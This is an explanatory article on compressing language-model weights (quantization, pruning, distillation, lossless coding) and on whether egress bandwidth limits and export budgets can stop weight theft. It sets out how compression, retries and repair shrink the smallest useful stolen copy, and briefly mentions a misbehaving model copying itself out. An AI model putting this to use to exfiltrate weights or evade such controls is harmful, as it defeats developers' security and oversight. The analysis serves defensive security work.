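# How small a useful copy of an AI model can be: quantization, pruning, low-rank compression, distillation and export budgets

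## What a model file contains and why its size matters for export limits

Model compression means storing a trained AI model in fewer bytes while keeping as much of its ability as possible. Engineers developed it to make models cheaper to run and small enough for ordinary hardware. It also matters for security, because some AI developers rely on the size of their models to make them harder to steal. They limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model, so that a file of hundreds or thousands of gigabytes can get out only slowly or not at all. How well these limits protect a model depends on how small a useful copy can be.

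### Weights, layers and tokens

A large language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with 100,000 entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. The code that runs the model is tiny by comparison, so anyone who has the weights more or less has the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes weights as the numbers that would, in the wrong hands, let people use its models without the protections it has built around them.

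Most weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, by looking up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by several weight matrices. Some of these matrices bring in information from earlier tokens (the attention part), and others transform each token's vector on its own (the feed-forward part). After the last layer, one more matrix, the output head, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

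In an example model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 32 layers, the embedding matrix holds 128,000 × 4,096 weights, or 524 million, and the output head holds as many again. (Some designs save space by using one matrix for both.) Each layer has three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, which together hold 176 million weights, and attention matrices that hold another 42 million. The 32 layers therefore hold 7.0 billion weights, and the whole model holds 8.0 billion. The embedding matrix and the output head account for 13 percent of the total, and their share grows if only the rest of the model is shrunk.

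That model is dense: every layer applies all of its weights to every token. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture of experts (MoE). In an MoE layer, many parallel subnetworks called experts replace the single feed-forward part. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the top few. If a layer has 64 experts of 100 million weights each and sends every token to four of them, it stores 6.4 billion expert weights but uses only 400 million for each token. MoE models therefore have two parameter counts. The active count, which is the number of weights used per token, determines most of the computation. File size depends on the total count, because the next token may go to any expert. A model with a trillion total parameters, such as the open-weight Kimi-K2.5, can use about as much computation per token as a dense model with a few tens of billions.

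### From parameters to bytes

The size of a copy follows from two numbers:

$$\text{payload in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

The payload is everything someone must hold in order to run that copy, and for an MoE model the parameter count is the total one. Developers commonly store weights in bf16, a number format that takes 16 bits, or two bytes. In bf16 an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 GB, which fits on a cheap thumb drive, and a 1-trillion-parameter model fills 2,000 GB. Fewer bits per parameter shrink both in proportion:

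| Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 8 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | 4 GB | 500 GB |
| 2 | 2 GB | 250 GB |
| 1 | 1 GB | 125 GB |

This is arithmetic only. Whether a model at two bits per parameter is still any good is a matter for experiment.

The formula can underestimate file size because a "4-bit model" often keeps some of its parts at higher precision. If an engineer rounds the layers of the 8-billion-parameter example to 4 bits and leaves the embedding matrix and the output head at 16, the layers take 3.5 GB and the two large tables 2.1 GB. The file is then 5.6 GB, or about 5.6 bits per parameter, 40 percent more than the nominal 4. Rounding methods usually also need extra numbers, such as a scale for each small group of weights. For a size limit, the relevant figure is the total number of stored bits divided by the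 original model's parameter count.

A checkpoint is the stored file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights. One that engineers save in the middle of training is much larger than the weights alone because it also holds data needed only to resume training. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the directions in which the weight should move) and one of their squares. A common setup stores each average in 32 bits, along with a 32-bit master copy of the weight. With the bf16 weights, that makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the smaller model and 14,000 GB for the larger. Someone who only wants to run the model can delete the additional data, which make up six sevenths of the bytes, without any loss of quality.

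### Limits on what may leave

A model's legitimate outputs are small compared with these files. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so about 500 million such answers would equal one 2,000 GB file. The export limit relies on this difference. It caps the number of bytes a data center can send out, so that customers still receive their answers but an intruder who has taken over every server inside cannot get a full copy of the weights out over the network.

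*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written in 2024 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is an early statement of the idea. He pointed out that emails and source code are small enough to steal quickly, whereas model weights are unusually large for secrets, and that a limit on total uploads is relatively simple to enforce. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that such a limit could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance that restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense.

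Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Whether a limit that low leaves room for the data center's ordinary business depends on how much the model sends out over its working life relative to the size of its weights.

Greenblatt expected the ratio to be favorable for a company's most capable model. He guessed that such a model processes at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, because a developer planning to generate far more than that would do better to spend more on training. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget, a model has about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, so generated tokens and parameters should be within a few orders of magnitude of each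 other. The ratio might be better still for MoE models, which tend to have more parameters. He thought the scheme less promising for cheaper mass-market models, because their output is much larger relative to their size.

His numerical example shows how thin the margin can be. He imagined a future model whose compressed weights take up 10¹⁴ bytes, and had it write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If each token takes a tenth of a bit to send, the books come to about 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. To reach that rate, the data center and the receiver both run the same weaker model, one whose loss would matter little, and the data center sends only the information that the weaker model cannot predict.

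A tenth of a bit per token was the optimistic case. In an experiment that accompanies the proposal, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token with small models, but Greenblatt thought a tenth unlikely without further measures. When Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations without loss, their best method reduced them to about 9 percent of the size of the raw token codes, or between one and two bits per token. At one bit per token, the 8 billion books take up as many bytes as the weights, which leaves no margin.

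Present-day traffic may also be too heavy for a tight cap on total output unless the outputs are first heavily compressed. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) puts OpenAI's output at roughly 1 TB (1,000 GB) of text per day and the size of a frontier model at roughly the same. A commenter on that post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights, partly from Elon Musk's statement that Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters, which would take 1.5 TB at 4 bits and 3 TB at 8. These are guesses from public remarks, and they appear to combine the output of all of a company's models, whereas Greenblatt's argument was about the best one. Still, if they are anywhere near right, a busy data center takes only about a day to send out uncompressed text equal in size to a model's weights.

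Greenblatt expected that an intruder who could run code inside the data center would also compress the weights, shrinking them by "some constant factor." He also considered that an intruder might use the data center to train a smaller imitation of the model, but judged this very hard to do without detection. Whether the compression factor is 2, 4 or 50 determines whether an export cap works, because the cap is a fixed number of bytes. In his illustration, the model's outputs are a tenth of the size of the weights, so a further tenfold compression of the weights would fit a full copy under any cap loose enough to allow those outputs.

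Rinberg and colleagues take some reassurance from text being generally easier to compress than weights, because defenders could then lower the export limit faster than attackers can shrink the file. But that comparison holds best when the copy has to be exact, and a thief only needs a copy that is still useful.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic put a form of export limit into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of outbound data from the environments where weights are stored. Anthropic called these controls more experimental than its other new security measures, most of which followed established practice at other companies. It expected the permitted rates to become low enough over time that even an intruder with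 deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. The attempt would show up as unusual bandwidth use, and security systems could then block the traffic. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which it considered a side benefit.

Anthropic has kept the controls and said little more about them. In its February 2026 risk report, it described limits on transfer rates that make removing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic counted these limits as an obstacle both to human thieves and to a misbehaving model trying to copy itself out. The company's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, uses the same wording. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next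 report, Anthropic still listed egress limits among ten controls that summer. It had redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. Throughout, the company has said that these protections cannot handle state attackers with novel techniques or insiders with access to the weights.

In 2025 Anthropic presented the controls as a step toward keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, Anthropic reported in an update to its safety roadmap that it had built prototype environments to find out how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models for inference (generating outputs) in isolated environments in the near future.

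### Rate limits and total budgets

Anthropic describes a limit on the rate of transfer but has not published a figure. Greenblatt's most ambitious version caps the total amount transferred. Compression affects the two limits differently.

Under a rate limit, the time a file needs to leave is its size divided by the rate:

$$T = \frac{S}{R}$$

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* uses the example of a single wire that carries 100 GB per day. At that rate, the 2,000 GB file takes 20 days to transfer. Compressing the file c-fold first divides both its size S and the transfer time T by c, so a fourfold compression to 500 GB shortens the transfer to five days. The 16 GB file of the 8-billion-parameter model takes less than four hours even without compression. A rate limit only gives defenders more time to notice a transfer, so a shorter transfer is less likely to be detected. If defenders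 have a 10 percent chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, their chance of catching it is 88 percent over 20 days and 41 percent over five. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation and concludes that compression can shorten a transfer from months to days.

A total budget, or export budget, caps all the data that may ever leave the environment while the weights are there. If the budget is 100 GB and the smallest copy worth having takes 125 GB, an intruder cannot get it out by waiting longer. Compression does not help the intruder until the copy fits within the budget, and then the protection fails completely. A rate limit alone is no substitute, because it caps the total only if someone also fixes the period. At 100 GB per day, 36,500 GB can leave in a year, enough for 18 uncompressed copies of the trillion-parameter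 model.

Four main methods make a copy smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Pruning deletes individual weights or whole components, such as some of the experts in an MoE model. Low-rank factorization replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. At rank 512, for example, a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix of 59 million weights becomes two matrices with 9 million weights in total. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate the original, and the student is exported in place of the original.

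An export budget has to be smaller than the smallest useful copy of a model, which can be much smaller than the developer's file. A budget of 1,000 GB blocks the 16-bit file of a trillion-parameter model but easily lets the 4-bit version through. All but the mildest of these methods lose something, so a copy counts as useful only if it keeps enough of a named capability to matter to whoever holds it. The size of the smallest such copy may differ from one capability to the next, and nobody can work it out from the parameter count.

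## How to tell whether a smaller copy still has the capability

Researchers usually measure how much capability a compressed model has kept by its recovery, which is its score as a percentage of the original's score on the same test. A copy that scores 72 where the original scored 80 has a recovery of 90 percent. Recovery depends heavily on the test. A two-bit copy of one small model has a recovery of 93 percent on a set of standard language tests but 47 percent on competition mathematics, so the size of the smallest useful copy depends on which test is used to judge usefulness.

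### Five kinds of test

Perplexity is the cheapest. The tester feeds the model an existing text and notes the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. During the test, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, not from its own earlier predictions, so perplexity cannot show whether small mistakes would build up into large ones when the model generates text.

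Multiple-choice tests need almost as little computation, because the tester only compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers. They do not check whether the model can work through a long problem, and random guessing scores about 25 percent on four-option questions, which inflates recovery. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested a published two-bit file of Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. The file averaged 38.2 on seven standard tests, most of them multiple-choice, against the original's 58.9, a recovery of 65 percent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the file got 1 percent right and the original got 91 percent.

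In the other three kinds of test, the model has to produce something. For MATH-500, it writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Sukthanker and Cameron drew four answers per problem, allowed up to 32,000 tokens for each, and counted an answer only if the model finished its reasoning and got the right result. A strict score like this combines finishing with being correct, and it depends on the token limit.

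Code tests run the programs a model writes and check their output. HumanEval+, a common set, has only 164 short Python problems, so a difference of three or four points between two copies may be chance. Scores on short problems are also weak evidence of how well a copy would work on a large code base.

Agent tasks come closest to that work. The model edits files, runs commands, reads the results and carries on, often for more than a hundred steps. In DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks, the average task takes about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, according to Kim's *NariQ* (2026). One pass through the set therefore takes about 94 hours of agent time. The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

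### Where cheap tests mislead

ThinkBit is a method for rounding weights to about two bits. To find out what each stage of the method contributes, Sukthanker and Cameron left stages out and tested the resulting copies of Qwen3-1.7B:

| Copy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Seven-test average | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bf16 | 16.67 | 58.9 | 91.2 |
| Full method | 16.54 | 54.6 | 43.0 |
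| Without recalibrated scales | 16.68 | 54.5 | 37.0 |
| Without the search for rounded values | 16.53 | 53.7 | 35.0 |
| Without either | 16.53 | 54.8 | 32.1 |
| Same bit width in every layer | 16.74 | 54.4 | 28.4 |

All five two-bit copies look about as good as the original by perplexity, partly because their training data included Wikipedia articles. Their averages across seven tests are also close, from 53.7 to 54.8, but their MATH-500 scores range from 28.4 to 43.0. The copy with the highest average scores 11 points lower on MATH-500 than the copy that does best on that test.

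A broken model can even have better perplexity than an intact one. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, randomly deleted half the experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model with 256 experts per layer. Perplexity on held-out code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of HumanEval+ problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 89.0 to 31.1 percent. According to Jha, errors don't compound in a perplexity test because the test supplies the correct text at every step, but they do when the damaged model writes on its own, and it ends up repeating itself.

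Formatting can distort perplexity more than compression does. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B had a perplexity of 12.2 on plain text and 170.8 on the same text in the model's own chat format, although it solves 92.7 percent of HumanEval+ problems. Quick spot checks were also unreliable. Jha ran eight fixed prompts through each copy to look for empty or repetitive output, and one Gemma copy that passed all eight solved only 9.1 percent of HumanEval+ problems.

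### Answers that never arrive

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and low-bit copies often fail to finish it. On MATH-500, the bf16 version of Qwen3-1.7B finished its reasoning in 99.2 percent of its answers. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, published two-bit files of the same model did so in 47 to 56 percent. The strict score is the percentage of answers that are both finished and correct. The best of these files finished 56 percent and had a strict score of 41.9, so about three quarters of its finished answers were correct. Larger models have this problem less often, and ThinkBit's two-bit copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 finished more than 96 percent.

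Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, distinguish two ways a model can fail to finish its reasoning. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before producing any answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer but keeps checking and revising it. When they rounded Qwen3-8B to two bits with GPTQ, a widely used post-training quantization method, its MATH-500 score fell from 92.4 to 17.2 percent, and it finished its reasoning only 24 percent of the time. Across the models and benchmarks they tried, changes in accuracy and in the share of looping answers had a correlation of −0.85.

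Looping does not explain every loss of accuracy. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, the two-bit copy of Qwen3-32B finished its reasoning 98 percent of the time but still scored 11 points below the original.

A low token limit makes this damage look smaller than it is. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions, the original Qwen3-32B improved and the two-bit copy hardly changed, so the gap between them widened.

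When a smaller copy gives a wrong answer, it has often already found the right one. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) rounded a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to three bits with AWQ, another common method. Its MATH-500 score dropped from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. They sorted the errors with help from another language model, which agreed with human labels over 95 percent of the time. In 139 of the 265 wrong answers (52 percent), the rounded model had reached the correct result and then abandoned it. The original model did this 19 times.

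To locate the damage, the same researchers compared the two models' predictions token by token. The predictions differed most at words such as "wait" and "but", which open a new line of thought, and least at mathematical symbols. Making 50 such words less likely during generation raised the three-bit copy's score from 47.0 to 61.2 percent. The higher score is somewhat inflated because they report the best of several penalty strengths. But the fix needs no training and adds nothing to the payload, so anyone with the copy can apply it.

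Another remedy is less relevant to a thief who has only the small copy, because it sometimes requires the uncompressed model. Alimaskina and colleagues stopped their two-bit Qwen3-8B whenever it began to loop, used its answer if it had already given one, and otherwise reran the problem on the uncompressed model. This raised the MATH-500 score from 17.2 to 74.2 percent.

### Longer reasoning for the same answer

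Even when a compressed model still gets the answer right, it may need more tokens to do so. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measure this as the relative increase in average reasoning length:

$$\text{token inflation} = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{compressed}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{original}}}{\bar{\ell}_{\text{original}}}$$

Reasoning length was averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. At four bits, simply rounding each weight to the nearest value made the reasoning of both Qwen3-4B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B about 43 percent longer. More careful methods added 4 to 14 percent. At three bits, the increase was 19 to 60 percent for the larger model and 25 to 292 percent for the smaller one. With AWQ at four bits, Qwen3-4B kept its average accuracy (73.2 against 72.5) and used 8 percent more tokens.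 The worst three-bit copies used several times as many tokens and were much less accurate.

The pattern was similar when the models called tools over several turns. Quantized to three bits, Qwen3-30B used 23.5 percent more reasoning tokens and made almost exactly as many tool calls as before, but its success rate fell from 56 percent to 47 percent.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Sukthanker and Cameron note that Ruikang Liu and colleagues found no such increase in 2025. The choice of method and data could account for much of the difference. GPTQ and similar methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. When Lian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with the model's own mathematical reasoning, the average accuracy of a three-bit Qwen3-4B rose from 28 to 65 percent, and its reasoning shrank from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Quantization-aware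 training, in which the model trains further with rounded weights, raised accuracy to 68 percent and shortened the reasoning to 9,500 tokens, close to the original model's 73 percent and 8,500 tokens.

Extra tokens raise the cost of serving a model to customers and can cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. They are much less of an obstacle to a thief who already has the copy and needs only more time and electricity to run the longer reasoning.

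### Long agent tasks

Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 150 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.8 percent of the time finishes 74 percent of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time finishes 47 percent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation overstates the problem, but a short test may still miss damage that matters on a long task.

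Kim reports that a three-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B from a research group at IST Austria scores 96.9 percent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 97.7 percent for the bf16 model. On DeepSWE, the three-bit file solves only 63 percent as many tasks as the bf16 model. The AIME scores are so close to the maximum that they can barely distinguish one good copy from another.

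Kim also developed a rounding method, NariQ, which tunes the rounded weights on text that the original model wrote during agent sessions. The table gives recovery for some of the copies on DeepSWE and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The results for the first four come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models.

| Copy of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per parameter | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score |
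|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| IST Austria | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

Recoveries above 100 percent are noise. NariQ's three-bit copy solved 47 tasks and the original 44, with one attempt at each. Unsloth and Kim also used different harnesses, so the two groups of rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the gap between the two three-bit files is too large to be due to chance. This matters for anyone setting a size limit, because one file's failure on a test doesn't rule out that somebody else could make a better file with the same number of bytes.

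Kim also measured KL divergence, which is how far each copy's next-token probabilities are from the original's. His data suggest that this test is more informative on text the original wrote in coding sessions than on ordinary questions and answers. On ordinary questions and answers, NariQ's two-bit copy diverges more than twice as much as IST Austria's three-bit file, yet it has the higher recovery on DeepSWE. On the coding text, the two diverge about equally. Divergence on the coding text ranks most of the files roughly as DeepSWE does, though one file from another developer does much worse on DeepSWE than its divergence would suggest. It is therefore useful for narrowing down candidates before running DeepSWE, which takes more compute.

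### What feedback, retries and repair recover

Feedback from running code can make up for some of the damage that compression does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition programming problems and let them run their programs up to five times before submitting. Four-bit rounding caused no statistically significant loss in any of the models, but it changed how one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, solved problems. Over three rounds of the test, the bf16 version solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after at least one run. For the four-bit AWQ version, the counts were 0 and 25. This copy would probably have scored far worse on a test that didn't let it run code.

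The evidence for "no loss" is weak. None of the models solved more than 14 percent of the problems, and the largest model's score fell by about three points, which was close to statistically significant.

Jha measured the effect of feedback more directly, on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and a similar set, MBPP+. Each model got a second attempt at every problem it had failed, and was given the input that broke its program and the correct output. The copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B included a 13 GB file, nominally two-bit but actually about 2.9 bits per parameter, and a 38 GB eight-bit reference. On the first attempt, the small file trailed the reference by about three points, based on separate scores for the two sets. After the second attempt, the small file scored 0.860 and the reference 0.858.

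Jha warns that showing the expected output inflates the repair rates, so only the comparison between models is informative. The small file was also only slightly behind before the extra turn. A more heavily damaged copy, missing three quarters of its experts, also improved with the extra turn but still finished 6.5 points behind the 13 GB file.

Someone who holds the weights can also just try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

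$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Qwen3-1.7B compressed with the full ThinkBit method scores 43 percent on MATH-500. If attempts were independent and each had a 43 percent chance of success, at least one of four would be correct 89 percent of the time. This is an upper limit, because the copy solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. It also assumes that the person using the copy can recognize a correct answer. Programmers often can, by running tests, but someone with an open research question usually cannot. Unfinished answers, the most common failure of small two-bit copies, are the easiest to retry because anyone can see that the model has not stopped and start it again.

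Further training can repair a copy more permanently. Jha took the version that kept a quarter of its experts and trained less than 1 percent of its parameters on 1,863 answers from the original model. The training took under three hours on one desktop-sized machine. It raised the HumanEval+ score from 0.787 to 0.841, closing 52 percent of the gap to the original. On MBPP+, it closed 23 percent of the gap. A thief without the original would need another source of good answers, such as responses saved earlier or the output of a different strong model. Jha did not test how well those would work.

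So a score from a single attempt is a lower bound on what the holder of a stolen copy can do. The holder faces no usage limits and can run the copy for as long as the hardware lasts.

### A working definition of a useful copy

A copy is useful for a named capability if it reaches a chosen threshold on a chosen test, given a stated allowance for retries and repair. The figure that matters for an export budget is the smallest payload that meets this condition:

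$$S_{\min} = \min\{\text{payload}(m) : \text{score}(m \mid \text{test, allowance}) \geq \text{threshold}\}$$

The test tasks should be similar in length to the real tasks and allow similar tools. For finding and fixing faults in large programs, DeepSWE is a much better test than HumanEval+, and perplexity cannot replace either.

The threshold can be a percentage of the original model's score or an absolute score, but it should take into account what the holder could get without stealing anything. One published two-bit file of Qwen3-1.7B is 0.78 GB and scores 41.9 on MATH-500. In the same tests by Sukthanker and Cameron, a 0.64 GB file of the freely available Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.0. Someone who can download the smaller model therefore gains nothing in mathematics from this compressed copy of the larger one.

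The allowance should match what the expected holder of the copy could do. For a capable group, a reasonable allowance would include many attempts per task, a way to run code, changes to how the model generates text, and some further training. A strict single-attempt test makes the smallest useful copy look larger than it is, so the export budget is set too high.

Kim's results show how much the threshold matters. For software engineering, measured by DeepSWE with one attempt per task, the smallest NariQ file with at least 90 percent recovery is 8.4 GB. At a 70 percent threshold, the 6.8 GB file also qualifies. The 6.8 GB file might also reach 90 percent with several attempts per task and tests to identify the successful one. Until someone measures that, a budget meant to protect this capability should be based on 6.8 GB or less.

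## Lossless coding and rounding to eight, four and three bits

Lossless coding can shrink a bf16 checkpoint by about a third without changing any weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits saves up to three quarters and usually does little harm to large models. At 3 bits, the damage depends on the size of the model, the rounding method and the task. But several leading open models are now released in 4-bit form, so their files already include most of these savings.

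### What lossless coding can save

A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent gives the largest power of two that is no bigger than the number, ignoring its sign, and the mantissa gives the position between that power and the next. For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent is −3. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but trained weights use only a few of them, because most weights in a matrix are of similar size. If the weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is a power of two, two exponents cover 57 percent of them.

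A code that gives common exponents short labels and rare ones long labels can exploit this. The smallest average length it can reach is the entropy of the exponents:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of weights with exponent i. For the bell curve, H is about 2.5 bits. Nikulin, in *Unweight*, a 2026 report from the internet company Cloudflare, gives about 2.6 bits for trained language models and describes the sign and mantissa as nearly incompressible. The limit for a whole weight is therefore

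$$1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 \text{ bits}$$

This is 66 percent of the original 16 bits. At best, the 16 GB file of an 8-billion-parameter model shrinks to 10.6 GB, and the 2,000 GB file of a trillion-parameter model to 1,325 GB. This limit applies when the code treats each weight separately. Using patterns across neighboring weights could in principle save more, but published coders save about 30 percent, or a third at most.

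DFloat11, one of the systems that Nikulin reviews, uses the variable-length labels just described and saves about 30 percent. ZipServ saves about as much with a simpler code. It gives each of the seven most common exponents in a matrix a 3-bit label and reserves the eighth label for exceptions, which it stores in full. Most weights then take 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 bits. Nikulin's own system, Unweight, saves less, about 20 percent of Llama-3.1-8B, because it compresses only the feed-forward matrices to keep the model fast while it runs. Someone who only wants to move a file can compress the whole file and unpack it once at the other end.

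Lossless coding saves much less space once the weights are rounded. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, cites tests of the lossless coder ZipNN on already quantized models. Files in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, did not shrink at all, and others shrank only to between 85 and 91 percent of their quantized size. The savings from lossless coding and rounding therefore can't simply be multiplied together.

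### Rounding a group of weights

Rounding usually works on small groups of neighboring weights, often 32, 64 or 128 at a time. The following steps round a group of eight weights to 4 bits.

1. Find the largest absolute value in the group, here 0.70. Divide it by 7 to get the scale, 0.10. (Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7, with one code left over.)
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. The weight −0.33 becomes −3.
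3. Store the eight whole numbers and the scale.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale. The −3 comes back as −0.30.

At b bits, the divisor in the first step is 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which is 127 at 8 bits and 3 at 3 bits. The table shows the example group at 4 and 3 bits. In the last column, the third weight is 2.80 instead of 0.70.

| Weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 3 bits | Restored from 4 bits, with third weight 2.80 |
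|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| 0.48 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| −0.09 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.27 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the scale, which is less than 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.12 at 3 bits.

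The scale also takes up space, commonly 16 bits per group. With b bits per code and G weights per group, the cost is

$$\text{bits per weight} = b + \frac{16}{G}$$

The group of eight therefore uses 6 bits per weight, which is why real groups are larger. With 4-bit weights, a group of 32 uses 4.5 bits per weight, and a group of 128 uses 4.125. Some methods also store a zero point, a whole number that shifts the grid so it can cover a lopsided group. With a 4-bit zero point and groups of 64, the total is 4 + 20/64 = 4.31 bits per weight.

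Recent Nvidia and AMD chips have built-in support for 4-bit floating-point formats, which use 8-bit scales. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights, so it uses 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4 has a more precise scale for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. In both formats, the values that the 4-bit codes represent are closer together near zero.

These figures apply only to the matrices that are rounded. *BPDQ* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports file sizes for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with a large vocabulary. The original takes 14.19 GB. With groups of 64, the 4-bit version takes 5.31 GB and the 3-bit version 4.54 GB. These files average 6.0 and 5.1 bits per parameter because the embedding matrix and the output head stay at 16 bits. For this model, going from 4 bits to 3 shrinks the file by only 14 percent.

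### Outliers

The last column of the table shows how one large weight affects its group. The scale rises from 0.10 to 0.40, three of the seven ordinary weights round to zero, and the other four round to 0.40 or −0.40.

Jokar measures this effect with the crest factor, the largest absolute value in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. If rounding errors spread evenly over the range from minus half a step to plus half a step, the strength of the weights relative to that of the errors (both measured as mean squares) is

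$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{12\,(2^{b-1}-1)^2}{\text{CF}^2}$$

where CF is the crest factor. It is 1 if all weights in the group have the same magnitude.

| Bits | Signal-to-noise ratio, crest factor 1 | Signal-to-noise ratio, crest factor 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 194,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 588 | 9 |
| 3 | 108 | 1.7 |

The outlier divides the ratio by 64 at every bit width. The errors are still tolerable at 8 bits, but at 3 bits, where the formula is only rough, they become more than half as strong as the weights. This is why 8-bit rounding is generally safe and why most research is about 4 bits and below. Developers now often use an 8-bit copy as the baseline, as Jha did when measuring damage to coding models.

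Smaller groups confine an outlier's effect to fewer neighbors but need more scales. Another remedy is to change the numbers before rounding them. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeQuant2*, give the identity behind these methods. If X holds a layer's inputs and W its weights, then for any invertible matrix T,

$$XW^\top = (XT)\,(WT^{-\top})^\top$$

A layer's weight matrix can be transformed before rounding in a way that preserves the layer's output. If the transformation is a rotation, it spreads each outlier over many weights. In an example by Jokar, rotating a group of 16 values lowered its crest factor from 3.7 to 1.9 and nearly tripled the signal-to-noise ratio at 4 bits. Engineers can often merge the rotation into the stored matrices, in which case it adds nothing to the payload.

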